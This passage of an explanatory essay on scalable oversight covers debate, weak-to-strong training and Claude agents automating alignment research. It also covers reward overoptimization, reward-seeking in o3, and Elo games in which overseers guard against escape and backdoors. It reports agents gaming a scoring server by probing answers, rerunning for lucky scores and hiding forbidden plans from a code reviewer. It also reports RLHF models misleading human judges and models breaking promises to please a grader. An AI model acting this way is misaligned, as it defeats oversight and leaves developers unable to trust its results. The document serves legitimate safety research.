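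Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence for the truth, but someone still has to know that the evidence is independent. Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. Irving suggests using the same or a similar model for both and letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or her context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob cannot defend against. People give the final verdict, so the protocol inherits any error they consistently make. Irving calls this "a big issue", particularly when AI does safety research, because people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

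### A first attempt at training

The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody can run it on questions whose answers are unknown. In practice, Bob has to learn by playing. The recommended approach is to update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

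Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with small language models on reading questions from QuALITY. Most of their tests used a one-billion-parameter model for both roles, and others used models with three and eight billion. They trained Bob after every batch of debates to give accurate probabilities, and updated Alice once every five batches. Larger commercial models checked the final claims.

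Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative or near zero, and her behaviour barely changed from the original model's. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim she was supposed to break down, and Bob's answers were all close to 50%, even though he could read the whole story.

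Guan and Hou see a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, but say that their results do not refute the method. The models were tiny by current standards, and the debates were too shallow for obfuscation to arise, which Guan and Hou did not measure in any case. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about whether prover-estimator debate would work with capable models. It does show how trial and error could lead developers to reject the method. A team that compared methods at this scale would drop prover-estimator debate and might keep a simple critic, which would score better but have no defence against an argument whose flaw it couldn't find.

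## Training on weak labels, and AI agents that search for better methods

Critics, decomposition and debate are all meant to improve the judge's verdicts. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers assume that some verdicts will stay wrong. They train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, hoping it will learn the task and not the weaker model's mistakes.

Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and a large model is trained on those labels. The small model gets most reviews right but takes sarcasm literally. The large model has read enough text to recognise sarcasm, so the labels may only need to show it that the task is about the reviewer's opinion. It would then label sarcastic reviews correctly, even where the small model's labels are wrong. But it might instead learn to go by the literal words, which fits the labels even better. If the small model's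 mistakes were random, there would be no such rule to learn.

### The first experiments

Burns and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The researchers measured success by performance gap recovered (PGR), on which a student trained on correct answers would score 100%.

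| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often above 50% for the largest students, and above 20% even with very weak teachers |
| Chess puzzles | Above 40% when teacher and student were close in size, near zero with the smallest teachers |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Plain training worked worst on the last task, which is the closest to real oversight because it is what a reward model does in RLHF.

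Burns and colleagues improved some of these results with simple changes. Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it disagrees with its teacher, so they added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when the teacher disagrees. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, adding the term gave slightly worse results than ordinary training.

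On chess, results improved when the training went in steps, with each model labelling examples for a somewhat larger one. The same approach brought only small gains on language tasks and none on predicting preferences. Extra training on predicting the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without information about which answers people had preferred, did improve preference prediction, adding roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to the PGR. No change worked in every setting, so a developer who picked one for its results on language tasks could not count on it to improve a reward model.

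Students also learned their teachers' errors. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

Later theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its mathematical framework, a student trained on weak labels does not in general converge on the right answer, however much data it gets. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the limits mainly to the quality of the teacher and to training too long on its labels. In earlier studies, students with weak teachers had repeatedly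 done worse than students trained on correct answers. To address this, *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust, and describes the result as "near-lossless".

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. First, their strong models had never practised predicting what a small model would say, and the larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than the smaller ones did. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, so they could easily learn to repeat a human supervisor's mistakes. Second, the strong models had read plenty of human text about tasks like the ones in the tests. No such text will exist for abilities that no person has, and these may be harder to draw out.

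### Claude agents take over the search

Burns and colleagues tried their changes by hand. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this job to AI agents, which hill-climbed on an oversight method.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each could write and run code, post findings to a shared forum and reuse the others' programs. The teacher model in their experiments was an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies is preferred. The researchers removed the correct answers from the agents' working environment, but the agents could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that compared them with the answers and returned a PGR.

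| | Human researchers | Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Two of the study's authors | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Work | Seven days tuning four published methods | Five days, 800 hours in total across the agents |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The agents' whole search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison is biased towards the agents because they could invent methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. The agents also worked far more hours, equivalent to about 20 working weeks for one person. But a developer can buy agent-hours much more easily than it can hire researchers, so the extra hours are a real advantage of automation.

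The researchers had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human score, but well short of 0.97. A fixed workflow also made the agents perform worse, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had run small, quick tests of an idea.

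### How the new methods work

Several of the agents' methods relied heavily on what the strong model had already learned. One of them, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong and corrected the label using the strong model's prediction.

Suppose the teacher prefers reply A, and on comparisons like this one it picks the better reply 70% of the time. Before any training on the labels, the strong model gives A only a 10% chance of being better. Bayes' rule combines the two:

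$$P(A \text{ is better}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.21$$

The method therefore trains the student mostly towards B, against the teacher's label. It then uses the trained student's predictions to improve its estimates of the teacher's errors, and repeats the process.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that seems to separate right answers from wrong ones. It gives more weight to training examples where this pattern agrees with the teacher. It then adjusts the student to be confident, and to be consistent when the two replies swap places. If the student gives a reply an 80% chance of being better when that reply comes first, it should also give 80% when the reply comes second.

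Neither method uses correct answers to train the student. The agents did use them, through the server, to learn which methods were worth keeping.

### How the agents gamed the score

On the maths task, where the student had to judge whether solutions were right, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model, and which of those groups contained more correct ones.

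Agents could even extract correct answers from the server. For example, an agent could submit 1,000 predictions, get a score, then change only one prediction and submit again. If the score went up, the new prediction was right. Agents used this trick on the five test questions they were least sure about. One agent took a simpler tactic to an extreme. It trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.

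Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, because submissions were unlimited, their test questions had in effect become part of the search.

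They had also included test questions from different sources than the training data, a common way to catch shortcuts. This failed on maths and coding because the new questions had the same exploitable patterns, so the shortcuts still worked.

### New tasks and a larger model

A stricter check is to test a finished method on a different task. Wen and colleagues did this with two methods that the agents had developed on chat replies, changing only the methods' settings.

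The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about double the best human-tuned result. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. It depended on the strong model's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that trains Anthropic's products. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. The method needs the strong model to have clear preferences of its own between replies, but on this data they were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited those preferences poorly, since they only asked the model for an immediate "A" or "B" and never let it reason first.

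Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' "most effective method", but the full report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. So the method that reached 0.97 may do better at that scale, or may fail for some other reason. The only reported test on a large commercial model found no clear benefit.

### Ten failures with public benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had Claude agents look for ways to train ten known kinds of bad behaviour out of a model, rather than ways to supervise one.

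Chen and colleagues chose these behaviours partly because public benchmarks already measure them. In the first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the revised version, they refer more cautiously to evaluations fixed in advance. This is a better description, because some of the benchmarks use AI models to grade answers, and those graders can be wrong too.

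For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching for better methods. They could train a small open model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and could not use a stronger model's answers as training data. Chen and colleagues scored the training by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined the shares from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%.

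| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
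| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents mostly refined published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

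Chen and colleagues checked the results more thoroughly than in the April study. They rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability on three standard tests. They also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up in Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents tuned a method on just one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This is a good argument for tuning oversight methods on several tasks as well.

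### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human competitors had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested. The competitors contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check.

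The researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts per failure, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also point out that choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the result. For example, if 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the top one would typically look about five points better than it was.

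Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, but the researchers' figure averages all six human proposals, including the poor ones. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The comparison mainly shows how much it helps to have many attempts and a reliable score after each one.

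### Cheating under closer watch

This time the agents had to submit a training program instead of predictions, and a separate Claude model read its code before it could run. Another Claude model compared the code with a short description that the agent had to write before seeing any results. After the runs, a check of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, found cheating in 39.

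In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. One wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some of the 39 attempts involved more than one of these tactics, and only one attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its failure.

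The low rate is encouraging, but it includes only cheating that a Claude model could recognise. Anthropic thinks the check caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat, but says this might not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of the August study, a strong model worked on much weaker ones, the reverse of the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. Chen and colleagues also ran a small test in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for a slightly stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The test resembles a plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which each generation of agents works out how to align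 the next, and the gap between generations stays small.

In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

The 65% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the agent had tuned its data against the same kind of audit. Chen and colleagues also measured only the ten chosen failures and did not test whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Sonnet 5 was the weaker model, but it did not have to judge the stronger model's work on its own, because the audit supplied the score.

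### Searching without an answer key

The two studies provide good evidence that agents can improve a method quickly and cheaply when they have a trustworthy score, but neither tested a search without one. Chen and colleagues did not choose hard-to-supervise tasks, and they name scalable oversight as an example of one. Wen and colleagues could work on scalable oversight only because their strong model was a four-billion-parameter stand-in and the answers to the questions they used were already known.

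Anthropic hopes agents will find a weak-to-strong method that works across many fields. Developers could then use it to train agents to judge fuzzier things, such as the quality of a research plan. But nobody could calculate a PGR for research plans, so developers would have to infer from other tasks that the method worked for them too.

Suppose a developer tested the second April method on chat replies and maths, where it did well, and then used it to train a judge of research plans. If plans were more like code, the method would do harm, and the developer would have no score that showed it. Wen and colleagues discovered the failure on code because they had the correct answers.

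Methods that rely on the strong model's own opinions can also replace correct labels with wrong ones. In the worked example, the strong model's 10% estimate overrode the teacher's label, which is an improvement only if the teacher was wrong. Checking for consistency may not help, since a model that always predicts what people would say can be just as consistent as one that reports the truth. The April experiments could measure how often such corrections helped, but only for small models on questions with known answers.

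Faster search doesn't solve this problem. If two methods score equally well on every available test and only one is sound, more experiments of the same kind won't show which. Agents might help by designing better tests, though Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated alignment research can itself mislead people. Wen and colleagues could still understand the methods their agents found, and checking them took much less time than inventing them would have. They expect such methods to become harder to understand and check if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow.

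## What happens as training pressure and the capability gap increase

An oversight method can do well in a test and fail later even if nobody changes it. One reason is training pressure. The harder developers train a model against a judge, the more of the judge's mistakes the model learns to exploit. Another reason is the capability gap, or how much stronger the supervised model is than its judge.

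### A judge that never improves

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Reed asked why passing human level should matter so much, given that superhuman Go programs have caused no catastrophe. Irving replied that a Go program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength quickly becomes a bad player. It learns moves that work against that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, who was once about a 1-dan amateur, says his own play gets worse when he faces too many weak opponents at a high handicap.

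A fixed judge is like the weak opponent, because it learns nothing from the wrong answers it approves. The comparison is imperfect, because the Go program ends up weak. As Reed pointed out later in the interview, this suggests that bad supervision would hold back capability too.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human preferences, they used the scores of a reward model with six billion parameters as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised language models against the smaller models. Because they could check the true reward throughout, they could see where further optimisation stopped increasing it.

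They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, called best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The true reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the starting model, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the judge's errors pull it back down. Both depend on the judge and the optimisation method.

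Suppose a team uses best-of-$n$ to compare two judges. In this hypothetical example, judge A has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and judge B has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Distance $d$ | Answers per question | True reward with judge A | True reward with judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
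| 4 | about 24 million | 0.80 | 1.60 |

With judge A, the true reward peaks at a distance of 2.5 and then declines. Judge A's own scores keep rising throughout the table because it picks its highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets. A team that tested both judges with six answers per question would choose A, but would have done better with B if it then optimised much harder. Developers who choose oversight methods by trial and error at low pressure can therefore pick one that is worse at the pressure they will use.

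In the experiments, larger reward models held up better, and so did those trained on more comparisons. Making the language model about five times larger did not make the decline noticeably worse, which is mildly reassuring about the capability gap. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, but here the penalty brought no more true reward at a given distance from that point, so it worked much like stopping early. With either method, developers need ground truth to find where true reward peaks, as in the weak-to-strong experiments.

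People can also be the fixed judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three to ten minutes to check each answer to a reading question or programming problem. Ordinary RLHF made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Although nobody had told them to mislead anyone, the trained models picked out or invented supporting evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

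The people had not become worse judges. Training had changed which wrong answers they saw.

More training does not always make results worse. In Google DeepMind's debate experiments on maths problems, accuracy rose along with reward. Debate may be a better way to judge answers, so that accuracy peaks later, or the training may just have stopped before the peak.

### Models that aim for the grader's approval

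A model can exploit a judge without knowing that the judge exists. It can also form beliefs about what the judge wants and act on them, which is called reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A well-known boat-racing program hacked its reward by going in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of reward to seek. A coding model that decides not to fake its test results because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves as intended.

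Cases like the coding model make reward-seeking hard to measure. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an earlier promise to be honest. The more the copies' behaviour differs, the more it depends on what the model thinks the grader rewards.

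The documents had to describe two authorities with opposite wishes, because in earlier trials that described only one, models assumed that other authorities wanted the same thing. The researchers also did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and do what it thought the testers hoped to see.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run meant to improve its capabilities, which included no safety training.

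| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. The belief that honesty was rewarded is what changed its behaviour. Results on harmless matters of coding style were similar. Over 14 evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed much less. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

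These results don't cover the o3 that people used, which had safety training, and the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous author vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, but we can't tell which from this comparison. However, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell.

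### Why the trait can spread

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours become common during reinforcement learning. In the kind of training it describes, the model makes several attempts at each task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the attempts show some trait, and these attempts beat the average by $\bar{A}$. In each batch, the trait's weight in the model then grows, on a logarithmic scale, by

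$$\kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If attempts with the trait score $g$ higher than those without it, they beat the average by $(1-\pi)g$, so the push is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$. A trait that appears in 1% of attempts gets about a ninth of the push that the same trait would get at 10%. It can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. Developers who look for a bad trait early in training and hardly find it have therefore learned little about how common it will be at the end, unless they also know how well it pays.

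Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in the training tasks is one such pressure for reward-seeking. In its toy model, with enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

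Suppose training consists of 10,000 updates spread evenly over ten tasks. A trick that works on only one task gets 1,000 updates, while a strategy that works on all of them, such as working out what the grader rewards, gets 10,000. With 1,000 tasks, the trick gets ten updates and the general strategy still gets 10,000.

But so is doing what the user wants, and the counting argument doesn't favour one over the other. If the judge is always right, both strategies earn the same reward. The reward-seeker earns more only where the judge is wrong, because it gives the wrong answer that the judge prefers. An oversight method that makes few mistakes therefore gives reward-seeking little advantage, although it doesn't remove a reward-seeker that is already there. Adding more kinds of task is the usual fix for a model that has learned a narrow trick, but it may not help here either, since a model that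 correctly predicts each new grader will score well on every task.

### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Training changed the models in these experiments. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead varied the capability gap without training, by having 14 language models play four games against one another. In each game, one side, the Guard, tries to oversee the other, the Houdini, which tries to evade that oversight.

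They gave each model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An equally rated Guard wins 50% of the time. One rated 100 points lower wins 36%, one rated 200 points lower wins 24%, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

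They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They then fitted game ratings against general ability. They expected a curve that is flat for models too weak to play, rises in a straight line, and goes flat again once more ability brings no benefit. This shape fitted well in a simple counting game, where models stopped improving once they had found the winning strategy. For the four oversight games, they kept only the parts of this shape that the data supported.

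| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of more general ability | Success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the hidden killer | Helps both sides, villagers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | Helps the attacker much more | 10.0% |
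| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping a fictional company | Helps the Guard, not the AI | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in Debate does little better than tossing a coin, which would be right 50% of the time. Debate's score still looks far better than the others because random play almost never wins the other games.

The figure for Backdoor Code may overstate the risk of deception. Stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, but these were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. In Wargames, a language model decided what happened in the story, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

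All four figures are also extrapolations, because no two of the 14 models were 400 points apart. Their Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a difference of 274 points.

### A chain of ever stronger overseers

The table already gives the success rates developers would get by splitting the gap into the best number of steps. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Using more steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed, so each added step is another chance to fail.

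In the simplest case, general ability helps both sides equally. Let $\Delta$ be the total gap, $n$ the number of steps, and $a$ the Guard's rating advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - a)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Steps | Game that favours the Guard by 400 points | Game that favours neither side |
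|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

In the game that favours the Guard, a chain of four steps is best. Each step succeeds 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time. In the even game, every added step lowers the chance of success, because a chain can only increase an advantage that the overseer already has.

For this case, Engels and colleagues prove that the best number of steps approaches $\Delta \ln(10)/400$, or about one step for every 174 points, when the game favours the Guard very strongly. They also prove that one step is best when the game is even or strongly favours the Houdini. Using the ratings from their own games, they found that in Debate, Mafia and Wargames the best number of steps grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, but one step was best for large gaps because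 attackers gained much more from general ability than defenders did. Even with the best number of steps, oversight generally succeeded less often as the gap grew.

The chain also relies on each model becoming a trustworthy overseer of the next, which the games did not test. A Guard wins a game by catching or stopping the Houdini, and that doesn't make the Houdini trustworthy. Developers would have to make it trustworthy through training, and the problems with fixed judges and reward-seeking would then apply at each step. A model that behaved well only because it expected its overseer to catch any misbehavior would pass its own step but be a poor overseer for the next.

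The calculation also treats the steps as independent. If all the overseers came from the same company and learned from similar data, they might share a blind spot. Engels and colleagues say that dependence between steps could make errors grow or shrink.

### Is there a sharp change at human level?

Irving thinks good behaviour could change suddenly as models pass human level. The curves from the four games are smooth, which seems to be evidence against this.

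Human level has no special meaning for a training algorithm. Go programs passed it safely because the rules of Go determine the winner, so no person had to judge the moves. Trouble should start when a model becomes more capable than its judge, human or AI, and researchers can study this by using weak models as judges. Engels and colleagues did so in every game and report no sudden drop at the point where the supervised model becomes stronger than its overseer. This is evidence against a sudden drop in what overseers can detect, but it is limited because the Elo formula is smooth by construction and would tend to blur a small jump.

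Extrapolating from these curves could go wrong in several ways. For example, overseers may stop improving while the models they oversee keep getting better. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched and the supervised model then gains 400 rating points. The overseer's chance of success stays at 50% if it also gains 400 points, but falls to 9% if it has reached its plateau. A straight line fitted to data from before the plateau would not predict this drop. Human judges are already close to a plateau, since people improve far more slowly than models do.

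The measure of general ability may also fail. Arena ratings come from human votes, so once people can't tell a better answer from one that only looks better, a model's rating can rise without any gain in ability or fail to reflect a real gain. This makes the scale unreliable near human level, where Irving expects the change.

The games also left out training pressure. Their Houdinis were ordinary models prompted to misbehave, and none had trained against the Guards. Gao and colleagues varied the pressure, but with models of modest size. In real development, training pressure and model capability increase together, as stronger models train longer against judges that may not improve as fast. Neither study measured the combined effect, which could well be worse than either curve suggests.

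The best experimental support for a sudden change comes from the o3 results. Two copies of the same late version, differing only in what they had read about the grader, broke a promise 87% and 9% of the time. If a model is honest because it believes the judge rewards honesty, it might stop being honest when it realises that the judge can no longer tell, even though its abilities could have grown smoothly up to that point. The researchers planted the beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would reach this conclusion on its own. But it does show that behaviour can depend heavily on a belief, and a curve of ability against success wouldn't reveal this.

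Reed suggested that the current situation might be encouraging, since models are already superhuman at some tasks and developers can still find and fix problems. Irving gave this some weight, though less than people at the companies do, because he thinks the shift may not have happened yet. His reply is hard to refute with evidence from before the shift. But models surpass their judges on different tasks at different times, so a sharp change, if there is one, should show up on some tasks well before others. Averaging over many tasks could easily hide it.

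Judges' ability to detect problems seems more likely to decline steadily than to drop suddenly. Irving's wider argument holds in both cases, because an unsound method eventually fails either way. But a gradual decline would give more warning, because developers who still had correct answers to compare against could see the method getting worse.

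## Why a wrong choice could go unnoticed

Developers can correct a failing oversight method only if they notice the failure. Irving expects them to notice when a method makes models less capable, but when a method produces a capable but misaligned model, he thinks they may find out too late to fix anything.

### Weak models and misaligned models

DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the team at one point trained a version against itself and past versions, and its rating rose until it looked superhuman. Then a person played it and won easily. Irving said the program had adapted too closely to the odd opponents it trained against, and that it won easily after the team adjusted the training.

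The misleading rating did little damage because the team had a good independent check. A strong human could play the program, the winner was clear from the rules of Go, and a loss harmed nobody. Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo, told the University of Toronto that it is hard to know whether results against other programs are accurate until the computer plays a human.

Irving expects something similar with language models. If a flawed oversight method makes a model bad at its work, people find they can't use the model, and the developer fixes the method. He thinks this happens eventually, though it may take a while if the model works on problems beyond human level. But a misaligned model can be as useful as an aligned one until it has the chance to do serious harm. In the worst case it takes control, and nobody can then fix the method.

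A developer who judged methods only by how capable the resulting models were would sort them like this:

| | Aligned model | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | Keep the method | Keep the method |
| Weak | Drop the method | Drop the method |

Developers test their models for bad behaviour. Irving says they have sometimes trained models that lied more or hacked rewards more, and then gone back to fix the training, in some cases after release. He worries about methods whose bad effects these tests would miss.

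### The same failure rate, with different results

Even if all this is true, developers might make fewer mistakes with alignment than with capability, so Irving gives an example in which the two failure rates are equal. At each new generation of superintelligent models, the oversight method has a 20% chance of producing a weak model and a 20% chance of producing one that takes over the world. A weak model sets the developer back one generation.

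If failures in different generations are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ generations without a catastrophe is $0.8^n$.

| Generations | Expected number lost to weak models | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 51% |
| 5 | 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 2 | 11% |

After five generations, the developer has lost about one generation of progress to capability failures, which is annoying but tolerable. With the same failure rate in alignment, there is only a 33% chance that no catastrophe has happened.

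Irving chose 20% as an illustration, and the result depends on two further assumptions. The first is that failures in different generations are independent. If the developer uses one method throughout, and that method either works for all five generations or fails in the first, the chance of no catastrophe is 80%, not 33%. The real chance would probably be somewhere in between, since each generation differs from the last but inherits much of its training.

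The second assumption is that every alignment failure is a catastrophe. If developers could catch or recover from nine failures in ten, the risk per generation would be 2%, and the chance of getting through five generations without a catastrophe would be about 90%. That chance therefore depends heavily on how many alignment failures come with a warning.

### Flaws in superhuman Go programs

Irving says a developer will notice a weak model "almost by definition". Go is a good test of this claim, because every game has a clear winner and programs can play millions of games.

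Lee Sedol lost his match against AlphaGo but won the fourth game after a move that the program had not predicted. David Silver, who led the project, calls this kind of lapse a delusion, a persistent hole in the program's understanding of a position. The team knew before the match that AlphaGo had one in about a fifth of its games. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis told reporters after the defeat that it would help the team find weaknesses to work on (Fortune, 2016).

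The team did find and fix the delusions. In an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver says that they started with 100 positions that had caused delusions. A successor, AlphaZero, got all 100 right after more of the ordinary trial and error, with no special training on those positions. This fits Irving's account well, since the team could see the fault, measure it and watch it disappear.

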